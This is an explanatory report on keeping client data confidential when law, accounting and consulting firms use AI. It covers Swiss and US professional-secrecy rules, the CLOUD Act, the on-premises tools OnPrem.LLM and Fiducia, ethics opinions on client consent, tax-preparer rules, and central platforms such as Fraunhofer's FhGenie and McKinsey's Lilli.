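Swiss law is less settled. According to Burkhalter and colleagues, most Swiss legal scholars regard a cloud provider as the lawyer's auxiliary, like a secretary or an IT technician. An auxiliary shares the lawyer's duty of secrecy, so giving it a client's file reveals nothing to an outsider. The criminal lawyer Wolfgang Wohlers disagrees, and if he is right, a lawyer who sends readable client text to an AI service reveals a secret in the criminal-law sense, whatever the contract provides. Swiss lawyers also face a stricter disciplinary rule, which they can break through carelessness that seriously endangers a secret, even if nobody learns it. The crime requires intent,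 or at least acceptance of the risk, and someone unauthorised must actually learn the secret.

### Demands from foreign governments

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. They can therefore still demand a file held in a dedicated tenant in Frankfurt if an American company runs the tenant. Burkhalter and colleagues, who set out to design a system independent of US technology companies, cite a July 2025 news report that Microsoft could not guarantee that European data would be safe from such demands.

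For German lawyers this is partly a question of professional law. Section 43e allows them to give a provider abroad access to client secrets only if the secrets have comparable protection there or don't need it.

Encryption keys that the provider can't use would protect stored files from a foreign demand, and a European provider or the firm's own machines would protect them further. A firm with its own server would also receive most demands directly, so it could claim privilege before handing anything over. A provider may not know which files are privileged. But a global firm with a New York office can receive an American order itself, and moving its files from a provider to its own server in Munich may not change that. It is also unclear how often authorities use such demands to obtain professional firms' files from AI providers.

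### OnPrem.LLM in American research centres

*OnPrem.LLM* (Maiya, 2025) describes a free toolkit for using language models on documents that may not leave a restricted network. Maiya works at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A companion paper, *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025), applies the toolkit to the work of federally funded research centres, which analyse policy and technology for the US government.

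The toolkit can run on an ordinary computer or on a server with graphics processors. An analyst gives it a folder of documents, and it extracts the text, including from scanned pages and tables, and makes it searchable by meaning, keyword or both. The toolkit answers questions by finding relevant passages in the documents, and it shows which documents each answer came from. It can also summarise long reports around a chosen subject, sort survey responses into categories or extract specified facts from each paragraph. Staff who don't write code can do all this through a web page.

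The research centres have plenty of text that suits such a system. Maiya estimates that a language model can cut the time to categorise public comments on a government proposal from weeks to minutes. In other examples, the toolkit is used to find the statutes behind US procurement rules and to search research grants for new trends. All the published examples use public documents, so they show what the toolkit can do but not how well it protects secrets in daily use.

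Maiya first built the toolkit for local models only and added cloud models later. Processing stays local by default, but a user can switch to a cloud model by changing one line of code. The companion paper's sample program does this, switching from a Llama model on the user's machine to Anthropic's Claude. This is convenient for public documents, but a law firm that uses the toolkit for confidential ones should block connections to outside providers on its network. Otherwise, one edited line could send a client's file to another company without the client's knowledge.

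### A law-firm system from Bern

The study by Burkhalter and colleagues addresses a professional firm's needs more closely. They worked with a group from the Bernese Bar Association that wanted an AI tool for small law firms, and published the code of their prototype, Fiducia.

The lawyers' first priority was a tool that could summarise the facts in case files, put events in order and find evidence, with a source for each answer. When a user adds a case, the software splits the documents into passages and attaches a short note to each about its place in the document, so that a sentence like "the defendant agreed" keeps its context. A language model then extracts events from every passage and builds a timeline.

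To answer a question, the system finds the 30 passages closest in meaning and another 10 by keyword. A smaller model ranks these by relevance, and the language model receives only the best five. The user can click on a source to open the original document beside the answer.

The researchers estimated what a small firm would pay under three set-ups. Amounts are in Swiss francs.

| Set-up | To buy | Each year |
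|---|---|---|
| Everything on the firm's own server | About 7,000 | 2,400 to 3,200 for upkeep |
| Everything on a rented Swiss server | Nothing | About 5,100 for graphics processors and storage |
| Files on the firm's server, model from a Swiss cloud service | 4,000 to 5,000 | 2,400 to 3,200 for upkeep, plus a fee for each use |

They prefer either of the first two set-ups, for both cost and legal reasons. The cost argument is weak. The Swiss cloud service in their example charges one franc to read a million tokens, or several thick case files. A firm that pays an extra 2,000 francs for a server able to run the model could instead have the service read about two billion tokens. The extra money buys the firm control over who sees the files.

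The estimates also leave out a good deal. They assume 15 to 20 hours of upkeep a year to manage the server, but the researchers write that the prototype would need a team of software developers before a firm could rely on it. Adding about 60 documents took several hours on their server, which had no graphics processors.

The researchers didn't test the language model on the proposed 7,000-franc server. Their own server was busy with other experiments, so they ran the models through two outside services, using public court files from the Swiss Federal Archives, published official documents and an anonymised case. The main model, Llama 3.3 70B, has 70 billion weights and needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at its usual precision, but the two graphics cards in the proposed server have 64 gigabytes between them. A firm would have to compress the model to roughly a quarter of its size, which usually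 reduces accuracy somewhat, or choose a smaller one. The prototype shows that the design works, but a firm would need its own trial to find out whether the 7,000-franc server performs as well.

### What a firm gives up

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, which many firms could tolerate. The gap is wider for a firm with modest hardware, because the best open-weight models are far too large for two graphics cards. Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, was more than a year old when the Bern study appeared. It may still be good enough to find a termination clause or put events in order, but a firm that wants help with a difficult tax structure would probably notice the difference. A weaker model can also harm a client by misreading a contract, even if no confidential information leaks.

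Maiya describes a similar choice, in which an organisation can run a small model and accept weaker results, pay for the infrastructure to run a large one, or combine local and cloud models and manage the added complexity. Costs rise quickly with the size of the firm. A server for a five-lawyer practice can't handle thousands of consultants at once, and a large firm would also need spare machines, on-call staff and regular upgrades as better models appear.

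Security takes skill as well as money, and owning the server doesn't keep burglars or hackers out. A commercial provider has specialists who install updates and watch for intruders, whereas a small firm may have one contractor who visits twice a month. A firm that runs more of the system itself also has more settings to get wrong, and Kolochenko advises firms to have specialists test their cloud systems regularly. For a server inside the firm, Burkhalter and colleagues recommend a security strategy and, drawing on guidance from the Swiss Bar Association, say that client data must not leave the internal network. A firm that can't ensure this should not use confidential information in the tool.

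The contractor is also an outsider with access to client data. Under Swiss data-protection law, an IT company with systematic access is processing the data for the firm and needs a contract that limits what it may do, though a company that only comes across the data by chance during a repair generally isn't. A local system can therefore replace a large provider, which handles millions of customers' data under published controls, with a local technician who knows the clients by name.

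### Colleagues on the same server

Separate infrastructure protects least against leaks between matters. Fiducia requires a login, but it searches every document collection in the system unless the user selects a particular case in the settings. This does little harm in a small practice where everyone may see every file. In a firm that advises two rival manufacturers, a lawyer who forgot the setting could ask about usual price terms and receive a passage from the competitor's contract, with a link to the whole document, even though no data had left the firm.

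Burkhalter and colleagues describe no further check on which collections each user may search, and Maiya describes none for OnPrem.LLM. A firm could add such a check, but it would have to do the same work on a commercial platform. In the Prince Jefri case, KPMG had given its team separate file servers, and the House of Lords still found the information barrier inadequate.

Local hardware is more useful against this risk if matters don't share it. For a hostile takeover or a criminal investigation, a firm could set up one small server, load only that matter's files and give accounts only to the people working on it. A careless search by colleagues on other matters could not reach the files, because their platform would hold no copy or index of them. The team would have to accept a weaker model and lose access to the firm's other precedents, and someone would have to wipe the server when the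 matter ended. This would be practical for a handful of matters, but hardly for thousands.

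## The case for asking each client

When a firm sets up a separate server for one takeover, it has usually decided alone that the matter needs one. People who favour client choice would leave that decision to the client, who owns the secret and suffers most if it gets out.

Clients often know things about their own information that the firm doesn't. A manufacturer's lawyers might treat advice on redundancy terms as routine employment work, while the manufacturer knows that the file shows which factory it plans to close. The manufacturer may also have promised its customers that no AI company would receive their designs, and its lawyers may never have seen that promise.

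The firm also has a financial interest in the answer. Under a fixed fee, it benefits from the time AI saves, and a bigger searchable archive helps it win later work. The client gets at most some of these benefits but bears much of the loss from a leak.

### What Opinion 512 requires

The main American authority for asking clients is the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Before entering client information into a generative AI tool, a lawyer must assess the risk that people outside the firm will see it and the risk that colleagues will misuse it because they don't know it came from a client. These risks depend on the client, the matter, the task and the tool, so the ABA's ethics committee expects lawyers to read the tool's terms or consult someone who has.

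The committee worried most about "self-learning" tools, which add what users type to the material they draw on later. Suppose a lawyer enters the lowest settlement a client would accept. Months later, a colleague with a similar case asks the tool what such disputes settle for, gets that figure and passes it to another client. The committee thought this could happen even with a tool used only by the firm's own lawyers, and that the information could cross an ethical wall. It therefore said that lawyers need a client's informed consent before using the client's information in any tool whose design could lead its answers to reveal that information to others, even indirectly.

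To give informed consent, the client needs the lawyer's best judgment about why to use the tool and how it would help the case. The lawyer must also explain what kinds of information the tool would receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how likely later users are to get access to it.

A standard sentence in an engagement letter, such as "we may use AI tools in our work", gives the client none of this information. The client typically signs the letter before anyone knows which documents the case will involve. Under the ABA's commentary on informed consent, a lawyer generally may not treat silence as agreement, so an email asking clients to reply if they object would not be enough either.

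Lawyers don't need consent if they enter no client information, for example when they ask for general ideas on cross-examining an expert. But a question can reveal a client's affairs without naming the client. NWSidebar's *New Alaska Ethics Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports Alaska's warning that research prompts can themselves raise confidentiality issues, because AI tools often learn from them. If a lawyer known to act for one airline asks how an airline can cancel an aircraft order, the question may reveal that the client is considering cancelling one.

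Opinion 512 also requires lawyers to tell clients about AI in some cases, a separate duty from getting consent. Lawyers must disclose their use of AI if the client asks or the client's terms require it. They must also consult the client when the tool's output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle.

### Does the duty cover every AI tool?

Some commentators read the opinion broadly. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* describes it as recommending informed consent before lawyers use client confidences in generative AI tools, without limiting this to self-learning ones. Leben quotes another commentator who would require consent "even within a firm's 'closed system'".

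Leben replies that the requirement depends on how a tool is designed. The committee tied consent to tools whose output could disclose client information, and it limited its analysis to the tools available when it wrote. It also began by quoting the whole confidentiality rule, including the exception for disclosures the client has impliedly authorised. On this reading, the warning about standard engagement letters describes what good consent looks like when a lawyer needs it, and doesn't mean a lawyer always needs it.

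Leben's reading fits the text better. The committee explained at length how self-learning tools leak, which it would have had no reason to do if it had meant every AI tool. Most business products no longer train on customers' text by default, so the leak the committee described is now less likely at firms that use them.

But the committee's reasoning may apply more widely than Leben suggests. If a platform's retrieval search ignores the firm's information barriers, it can reveal one client's settlement figure to staff working on another matter, even if the provider keeps its promise not to train on the data. The firm should fix the search rather than ask for consent, because hardly any client would knowingly let a rival's advisers search its file.

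### What the states have decided

State opinions mostly support Leben's conclusion. The Texas Professional Ethics Committee's *Opinion 705* (2025) compares AI providers with copy shops and cloud companies, to which lawyers may give client documents when this is reasonably necessary for the work. The lawyer must be reasonably satisfied that the tool will not reveal the information to others or let anyone use it against the client. A lawyer who is not satisfied should, at a minimum, enter nothing confidential without the client's consent. A lawyer who is satisfied should still consider telling clients about the risks and "may need to secure client consent".

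The Texas committee supports Leben on what lawyers should do, but it reads the ABA's Opinion 512 more as the other commentators do than as Leben does. It cites the ABA and Florida as going "a step further" by suggesting that lawyers should obtain informed consent before using these tools.

The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (2025) separates consumer products from those with contractual assurances of confidentiality. It says lawyers should not use a consumer tool unless they can reasonably assure that client information is protected. With the other products, they should check the contract, and if the information is sensitive, they may also need to talk to the client and "in some instances" get informed consent. In one of its examples, a defence lawyer pastes a well-known client's name, case strategy and plea negotiations into a public chatbot. A tool with those contractual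 assurances would greatly reduce the risk, but the lawyer would still be wise to ask the client first.

According to NY Daily Record (2024), the ethics committee of New York City's bar association similarly distinguished closed systems, built on a firm's own protected databases, from tools that share users' inputs with third parties.

Florida leans more towards consent. Opinion 24-1, which the Florida Bar reports its governors unanimously endorsed in January 2024, recommends that a lawyer get the affected client's informed consent before disclosing confidential information to a third party's AI program. If the information doesn't go to a third party, Florida's confidentiality rule doesn't require consent. A firm running an open-weight model on its own server would therefore not need to ask, although its staff could still see files from matters they are barred from, a risk the ABA committee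 took more seriously.

Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports on a newer Florida proposal about AI agents. Lawyers would have to tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should also warn clients that chats and files the clients create with an outside AI service may not be privileged. An agent should never take a deposition or negotiate a claim. These proposals mostly inform clients rather than give them a veto over where their data goes. An ethics committee was due to vote on them in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

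California's 2026 guidance, which Leben quotes, generally requires informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that "may present material risks to confidentiality or security." The lawyer still has to decide which risks are material. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would change the rules themselves. Montgomery's *Public Comment Sought on Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) records a second round of comments in June on a revised version, which covers both communication with clients and confidentiality. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, also treat the two subjects separately.

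### Terms that clients set themselves

A client can set limits without waiting for its lawyer to ask. Under the ABA's Comment 18, "a client may require the lawyer to implement special security measures", even ones the professional rules don't require. The Washington opinion applies this to AI and accepts that clients may forbid particular tools or otherwise limit their use.

Large companies usually set such terms in outside counsel guidelines, which govern how their law firms bill, staff and protect their work. Leben notes that these guidelines may require particular tools or forbid certain uses. A firm that breaks them can lose the client or face a contract claim even if it has met every ethics rule.

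The wording of such terms matters. If a bank forbids "any use of generative AI", it may also rule out the legal research database its law firm uses every day, because vendors have added AI features to existing products. A ban only on "training on our data" would still let the firm send the bank's contracts to an outside provider and store them there for months. A more useful clause would list the permitted tools, state whether the firm may reuse the documents for other clients, and set a date for deletion.

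For management consultants, who have no professional regulator, these terms are often the only enforceable limit. Public bodies can also use procurement rules. A 2024 British government procurement note suggests questions for departments to ask bidders about AI, including whether it will form part of the service. It also recommends controls to stop bidders from training AI on confidential government information. Asking before signing lets a department choose another firm, rather than finding out halfway through a project, when it may have to accept the firm's methods or start again.

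### Accountants and tax returns

The AICPA's code already lets American accountants' clients object to having their confidential information disclosed to a third-party service provider. Before disclosing it, an accountant should tell the client, preferably in writing, that the firm may use such a provider. If the client objects, the accountant must do the work without the provider or decline it. The code makes an exception for administrative support, such as record storage and software hosting. A firm could argue that a rented model is just hosted software, but that argument is harder to defend when the model reads the client's ledgers and drafts conclusions about them.

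Tax returns have stricter protection. Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for a paid tax preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose information that a client supplied for a return, or to use it for anything other than preparing returns, unless the law or the client permits it. The basic penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A separate civil penalty applies even if the disclosure was neither knowing nor reckless.

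The Treasury's regulations predate generative AI, and their exceptions to the consent requirement suit it badly. A preparer may share return information without the client's consent with another preparer in the United States, including a company that provides auxiliary services, but that company may not make "substantive determinations" that affect the tax due. These involve analysing, interpreting or applying the law. An AI tool probably makes no such determination when it copies figures from a scanned receipt into a form, but it arguably does when an accountant asks it whether a restaurant owner can deduct the cost of a new kitchen. It is also unclear whether a general AI provider counts as a preparer. Another exception covers contractors who maintain or test tax software, but they may receive only the information that work requires.

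When no exception applies, the preparer needs the taxpayer's written consent before disclosing information. The taxpayer must sign and date the consent, which must identify the recipient, the purpose and the information to be disclosed. It lapses after a year unless it sets a different period. The preparer generally can't refuse to serve a client who withholds consent, although the regulations relax this rule when the disclosure is to another preparer helping with the return. Disclosure to a preparer outside the country also requires consent, so an accountant needs to know where the provider's staff and servers are.

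Under the same law, preparers may compile anonymous statistics from returns for certain business purposes, but they may not sell those statistics except as part of a sale of the tax business. A firm would therefore need its clients' consent to sell return data to an AI developer for training, even if it removed the names.

### 500 clients and three kinds of consent

Suppose a firm has 500 clients. Sixty refuse AI altogether, 340 allow it on their own matters, and the other 100 also let the firm reuse their documents as templates for other clients' work.

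| What a lawyer wants to do | Client refuses AI | Client allows AI on its own matters | Client also allows reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the client's contract | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Find the contract while drafting for another client | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed, unless an information barrier applies |
| Train an adapter on the contract | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed only if the client agreed to training |

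A firm with 500 clients, ten matters per client and 1,000 documents per matter holds five million documents. Nobody can label them individually, so each document has to inherit its client's choice from the matter it is filed under. Every tool must then check that choice before it sends any text to the model. Telling the model in its system prompt to ignore the documents of clients who refused would not respect their refusal, because the provider would already have received the text.

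Letting each document inherit its client's choice about AI fails when the document concerns more than one client. A buyer that allows AI may send its lawyers 300 contracts belonging to the company it wants to buy, and that company may also be a client of the law firm and have refused AI. Or an accountant may save a comparison of ten clients' profit margins in a folder that the platform can search. The cautious rule is to apply the strictest choice of anyone whose information appears in the document, but the software can't do that unless someone has recorded whose information it is.

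Clients also change their minds. If one withdraws consent after a year, the firm can stop new uses quickly. It then has to remove the client's passages from the search index and look for old chats and memos where staff pasted the answers. If the firm trained an adapter on the client's documents, it may have to retrain the adapter without them.

Firms can reduce the work by offering clients few choices and applying the strictest one to each new matter until the client answers. A guide from the Illinois ARDC, the state's disciplinary agency for lawyers, is less demanding. It includes a sample AI notice that firms can adapt for engagement letters or websites, discusses opt-out rights, and treats informed consent as a possible extra safeguard. A notice with an opt-out may suit a low-risk tool that needs no consent, but it would not satisfy Opinion 512 for a self-learning tool.

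### Can clients judge what they are agreeing to?

A lawyer who tells a client that the AI provider deletes data after 30 days is usually repeating the provider's terms, and neither of them can check that the deletion happens. If the terms change, the client's consent may rest on an explanation that is no longer true.

Large companies can handle a request for consent fairly well. A bank has security staff who can question a law firm about its tools, and it gives the firm enough work to get answers. Someone going through a divorce has neither advantage and may agree for fear of annoying the lawyer. The Texas committee says lawyers may not bill for hours that AI saved, so a client who pays by the hour may also pay more by refusing AI. Leben adds that in urgent or low-value cases, clients may be hard to reach just when AI would help most.

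It is also unclear how far consent can excuse the use of a tool with weak security. Under Comment 18, a client may give informed consent to forgo security measures that the rule would otherwise require. But the Washington opinion tells lawyers to avoid consumer tools that can't reasonably protect client information, and it is hard to see how a client who doesn't understand a tool could knowingly accept its risks. A client's consent also doesn't protect other people named in the file, such as witnesses and employees, who haven't agreed to anything.

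Clients are much better at judging consequences than at judging systems. A company director may not know what a search index is, but can say which competitor must never see the price list, whether the firm may reuse the company's contracts, and which project is too secret for the shared platform. A firm could ask about these things when it opens a matter and leave encryption and retention settings to its own specialists, who would remain responsible for bad choices.

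## The case for one central platform with separate tools for each practice

A firm that asks its clients what uses of AI they will allow still has to enforce their answers. If the tax group buys one AI product, the mergers group another and the consultants a third, someone must enter each client's refusal in three systems and notice when a team starts using a fourth. People who favour a central platform want the firm to run one system for everybody. Each practice group could build its own tools on that system, within limits that a central team sets and the software enforces.

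Large firms have mostly stopped debating whether to use AI. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) found that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology reported using AI tools made for legal work in 2025. LawSites' *ABA Task Force AI Has Moved from Experiment to Infrastructure* (2025) reports that an ABA task force concluded the profession should now work out how to govern and supervise the technology.

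### What the centre does, and what it leaves to the practices

The central team manages sign-in, access to models, security and logging. Every practice needs these, and running them separately gives the firm more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an associate leaves a merger team to advise one of the buyer's competitors. With one platform, the firm has to change her permissions only once, but with twenty AI products it may have to change them twenty times, and if it forgets one account she can still read the old files.

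A central platform can also combine the other three views. It can send routine questions to a rented commercial model, send the files of a hostile takeover to an open-weight model on the firm's own machines, and block AI use for a client that refuses it. The platform looks up which rule applies to each client, so users don't have to remember. Combining the three views is probably the best argument for a central platform, since a large firm is likely to have clients of all three kinds.

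Practices need different things from a chatbot, although giving everyone the same one would be simpler. In *FhGenie*, Weber, Linka and colleagues (2024) describe an internal chat system at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They found that very specific instructions made a general-purpose chatbot worse, so they kept its system prompt to about eight instructions, but they expected more specialised systems to need longer prompts. A tax group might want every answer to name the country and the tax year, which would be a nuisance to a mergers lawyer who wants a list of termination clauses.

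Legal limits also differ between practices. An American tax group must follow the federal rules on disclosing tax-return information. A mergers group worries more about a deal leaking, and even the names of some of its matters may be secret. Specialists in each group know these limits better than a central IT team does.

To keep this freedom safe, the platform needs a rule that a practice group's tools can narrow a user's access but never widen it. For example, the tax group can set its assistant to ignore some files a lawyer may open, but it can't use the assistant to give her a file the firm has closed to her.

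### One request from sign-in to log entry

Suppose a client wants to buy a manufacturer that has lost money for years, and asks whether it could set those losses against future profits. The mergers group runs the deal, and a tax lawyer has joined the team to answer the question. On a well-designed platform, her request might go through seven steps.

1. Sign-in. She uses her ordinary work login, which the firm's staff directory controls. When she leaves the firm, the directory closes her access to the platform as well.
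2. Choice of matter. She picks the purchase from a list of her own matters. The list omits everyone else's, because the name of a matter can reveal a takeover. If she only wants general research, she can choose "no client" and search public sources.
3. Barrier check. The platform confirms that she is still on the team, that no information barrier excludes her and that the client allows AI. It repeats the check at every request, because the firm might set up a barrier at eleven o'clock when she has been signed in since nine.
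4. Practice module. She opens the tax group's assistant for memos on the structure of a deal. It adds its own instructions to her question and searches the deal files and the group's collection of model documents.
5. Approved model. The platform decides which model receives the text. If the client insists on the firm's own hardware, the assistant can't override that by choosing a stronger commercial model.
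6. Answer. She gets a draft with links to the documents behind it. When she saves it, the platform files it with the deal, so that it takes on the deal's permissions.
7. Log entry. The platform records who asked, on which matter, with which versions of the assistant and model, and which documents the search supplied.

Each check reduces what the assistant can read. In a firm with five million documents, the tax lawyer might have permission to open 60,000. Choosing the matter cuts this to 1,200, and the client's terms exclude another 200. The tax group's collection adds 300 model documents that she may use. The assistant can therefore read at most 1,300 documents, even if the partner wrote its instructions badly.

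The figure holds only if the search stays within every limit, which is difficult to guarantee. The design also concentrates risk, because a mistake in the barrier check could expose files across the whole firm, whereas one in the tax group's instructions affects only that group's work. The central checks therefore need much more testing than anything a practice group builds.

### Four ways to customise the platform

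Practice groups can adapt the platform with assistants, document collections, adapters or agents. The table lists cautious rules for each, some of which a firm could relax with its clients' consent.

| Tool | Client data it may hold | Who may use it | How to test it | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | None in its instructions | The practice group | Read the instructions and try sample questions | Remove it from the menu and check for copies |
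| Document collection | Only documents whose clients agreed to reuse | The group, except staff whom a barrier excludes | Search for client names, using accounts on both sides of a barrier | Delete the documents and their search index |
| Adapter | None, unless clients agreed to training | The group, if it contains no client data | Compare answers with and without it, and try to extract training text | Detach it and delete every copy |
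| Agent | Only the files of its current matter, for as long as the task lasts | Named people on that matter | Run it on an invented matter with files it must not open | Cancel its permissions and stop its scheduled tasks |

An assistant can expose client information through its instructions, which the model receives every time anyone uses it. If a tax partner pastes an old memo into them as an example of good style, the assistant could repeat that client's tax position to the whole group. A reviewer should read the instructions in full, which takes a few minutes, and replace real examples with invented ones.

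A document collection is more useful and riskier. The mergers group might gather 300 past share purchase agreements so that lawyers can compare how sellers limited their liability. Removing the parties' names might not disguise an unusual deal, so the group could instead store only standard clauses that its own lawyers have rewritten. The collection would lose some detail about what real parties agreed but would be much easier to share across the firm.

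Adapters are harder to justify. The tax group could train one on its published guides to make drafts sound like the firm, but a few good examples in an assistant's instructions might do nearly as well. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so the firm would have to train a new one if it replaced the model. Training an adapter on client files would also put client information into its weights.

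A firm has to decide what an agent may do as well as what it may read. A mergers agent could go through a seller's documents, list the contracts that end if the company changes owners, and save the list in the deal folder. That requires permission to read one set of files and write to one folder. If the agent can also send email, it could send the list to the wrong client by mistake, and cancelling its permissions afterwards would not recall the message.

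The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced guidance from 2023 and, at the state supreme court's request, covers agents. Lawyers must carefully evaluate and limit an agent's access to the firm's email, files and calendars. The guidance warns that a badly configured agent may disclose information "across different matters", and calls for firms to have monitoring and access controls. An agent must not send client information outside the firm on its own without appropriate safeguards and human review.

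Robert reports that the Florida proposal would also keep agents away from activities that call for a lawyer's own judgment. The mergers agent could probably still find and list the contracts, but a lawyer would have to decide which ones the buyer should insist on renegotiating.

### FhGenie, an early central platform

Fraunhofer has about 70 institutes and 30,000 staff, who do much of their research under contract for industry. It classes its information as public, restricted, confidential or strictly confidential. When ChatGPT appeared, Fraunhofer allowed staff to use such services only with public information, which made up about 10 per cent of its information. It then built FhGenie, a chat system in its own area of Microsoft's cloud in Europe, and allowed staff to use it with restricted information as well. According to Weber and colleagues, that raised the share of work in which staff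 could use AI to 95 per cent.

A law firm probably wouldn't see the same improvement. The extra 85 percentage points came from restricted material, and the confidential classes stayed outside the system. Much of a law firm's work would presumably fall into those classes, since it concerns clients' disputes and deals.

FhGenie's sign-in works much like the first step of the tax lawyer's request. Staff use their existing login, personnel records supply the names of people who join or leave, and administrators at each institute decide who may use the system. At the time of writing, they had authorised more than 25,000 people. An institute resembles a firm's practice group, but its administrators control access to the chatbot rather than to particular files.

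That was enough because the first version had no document search. When Weber and colleagues wrote their paper, they were about to add it, starting with Fraunhofer's intranet and public web pages. A firm could likewise start with material that all staff may read before adding anything behind information barriers. This wouldn't solve the hardest problem, but it would let the firm find ordinary faults without putting a client's file at risk.

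In an early version of the chatbot, if a user asked for program code, their browser would run it. A poor internet connection could also wipe out a conversation. Everyone on a shared platform has the same bugs, although the central team only has to fix each one once.

Fraunhofer also gave research projects direct access to the model so that scientists could connect their own software. Each project, rather than each user, signs in with a security token. A professional firm that copied this would have trouble with its barrier check, because the platform could trace a document request to the mergers group's software but not to the person who made it. Each request would also need to include the user's identity.

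FhGenie did not keep users' conversations on its server. Staff could download a conversation to their own computers and upload it later to continue. Fraunhofer chose this design to protect employees' privacy and agreed it with its workers' council, which might have been able to veto the project under German labour law. Managers are not allowed to track what individual employees ask. In a law firm, this arrangement would make supervision difficult, and the downloaded conversations would leave extra copies of client data on laptops. A global firm's German office might still face similar demands from its own employees.

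Central platforms have since expanded in scope. Weber and colleagues declined users' requests for custom GPTs, which are assistants that users configure themselves, and for plugins, which connect a chatbot to other services. These roughly correspond to the assistants and agents that a practice group would now want. By 2024 the researchers could also cite business products with better data terms than those on sale when they began, so a firm starting today has less need to build its own chat window.

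### Lilli at McKinsey

The consulting firm McKinsey opened its internal platform, Lilli, to staff over three months from July 2023, according to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*. About a year later, McKinsey was planning agents for specific time-consuming tasks. Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Consultants Are Letting New Technology Take Over an Essential Part* reports that Lilli now has agents that make slides and charts, and others that do research. Consultants can also get draft slides from a short brief or have the system make a proposal's tone consistent.

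In early 2025 Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told The Stack how Lilli searches the firm's documents. McKinsey had processed "all of the firm's knowledge" into searchable collections. Lilli looks for passages by meaning and by keyword, and uses a language model's descriptions of the documents. A model from the company Cohere ranks the results, and McKinsey's own software then filters them for relevance. Lilli writes its answer from the best passages and cites the documents they came from.

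Wright was describing how Lilli finds useful passages, not how a firm decides what a user may see. If a tax lawyer asks about losses, the most relevant document in the firm might be the advice a colleague gave to the rival bidder last week, and a relevance filter would rank it first. The platform therefore has to remove documents the user may not see before it ranks the rest.

McKinsey's *Five lessons from Lilli's development* describes how the team paused deployment after the model began to make things up. The team also found that Lilli was misinterpreting consultants' questions because the developers had made a wrong assumption about how consultants classify information. It concluded that it needed clearer responsibilities and more frequent sign-offs, which slowed development a little but saved time on errors and rework. The classification error is a good reason to involve practice groups,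 whose members could have corrected the developers earlier.

Before releasing a new feature to everyone, McKinsey tests it on smaller groups, using measures like output quality and how deeply people engage with the feature. These measures could miss a breach of confidentiality. For example, a consultant might rate an answer highly because it contained a competitor's real prices. A firm with rival clients also needs testers who try to find information they should not be able to see.

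### Who may publish a tool, and for how long

Practice groups will build very few tools if a committee has to approve each one, but without any approval process the firm won't know what it is running. Most firms will probably want approval rules that get stricter as a tool reaches more people, holds more client data or can do more by itself.

A lawyer could save an assistant for her own use without asking anyone, as long as she attaches no documents and can't share it. To publish it to the tax group, she would need a partner in the group to accept responsibility for it and a reviewer on the central team to check it. The partner can judge whether its tax advice makes sense and the reviewer can judge whether its documents have the right permissions, but neither is likely to do the other's job well.

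Adapters trained on client files and agents that can send messages deserve a fuller review. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, describes how, at a large firm, a partner convenes a working group on AI policy, IT security reviews vendor agreements and the general counsel drafts the policy. The same people could approve high-risk tools. Walter points out that a solo practitioner has to do all of these jobs, which is why much of this approach makes sense only for larger firms.

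Every published tool should have a named owner and an expiry date. When the owner leaves, the platform could suspend the tool until someone else in the group takes it over. An assistant that drafts routine memos might reasonably expire after six months, and an agent built for one deal should expire when the deal closes.

A date isn't enough, because the underlying model can change sooner. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up* notes that legal products such as Harvey had incorporated GPT-5 within weeks of its release. The State Bar of California treats periodic reassessment as part of a lawyer's duty of competence, because updates can alter a system's capabilities and risks. The tax group could keep 40 questions with known answers, plus a few that the assistant should decline, and rerun them whenever the central team changes the model.

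The firm also has to decide whether it or the client pays for each tool. Under the California guidance, a general subscription is normally part of the firm's overheads, but the firm may charge a client separately for a tool customized for one matter if the fee agreement clearly allows it. The firm can charge only what the tool cost, unless the client gives informed written consent to a markup. If a mergers group bills one client for the full cost of an agent and then uses it on the next client's deal, it may have to justify the first client's bill.

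### The New York guidelines

The New York State Bar Association's guidelines of 31 October 2026 divide a firm's responsibilities in a way that fits a central platform fairly well. The right-hand column of the table illustrates who could take charge of each subject, but this allocation does not come from the guidelines.

| Guideline | Subject | Who could take charge of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6A | Confidentiality and data governance | The central team, with the general counsel |
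| 6B | Preserving confidentiality when using AI tools | The owner of each tool, and every user |
| 7A | Conflicts of interest | The staff who check conflicts and set up barriers |
| 9A | Responsibilities of the firm and its managers | The managing partners |
| 9B | Direct supervision of lawyers | The partner in charge of the matter |
| 9C | Responsibilities of subordinate lawyers | Each junior lawyer |
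| 9D | Supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems | The central team and IT security |
| 9E | Agents and systems authorised to act | The owner of the agent and the partner who uses it |

A shared platform can make these responsibilities unclear. If the tax group's AI tool puts figures from a client's rival in a memo, the tax partner may blame the central search, and the central team may blame the documents that the tax group uploaded. The firm should decide in advance who must stop the tool and who must tell the client. Managing partners can delegate this work, but a regulator may still come to them first.

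California's guidance bars junior lawyers from using an AI tool in a way that breaks their professional duties, even when a supervising lawyer tells them to. They can follow that rule only if they can see what a tool does with a file, so each tool's page should list its owner, its document sources and the work it is approved for.

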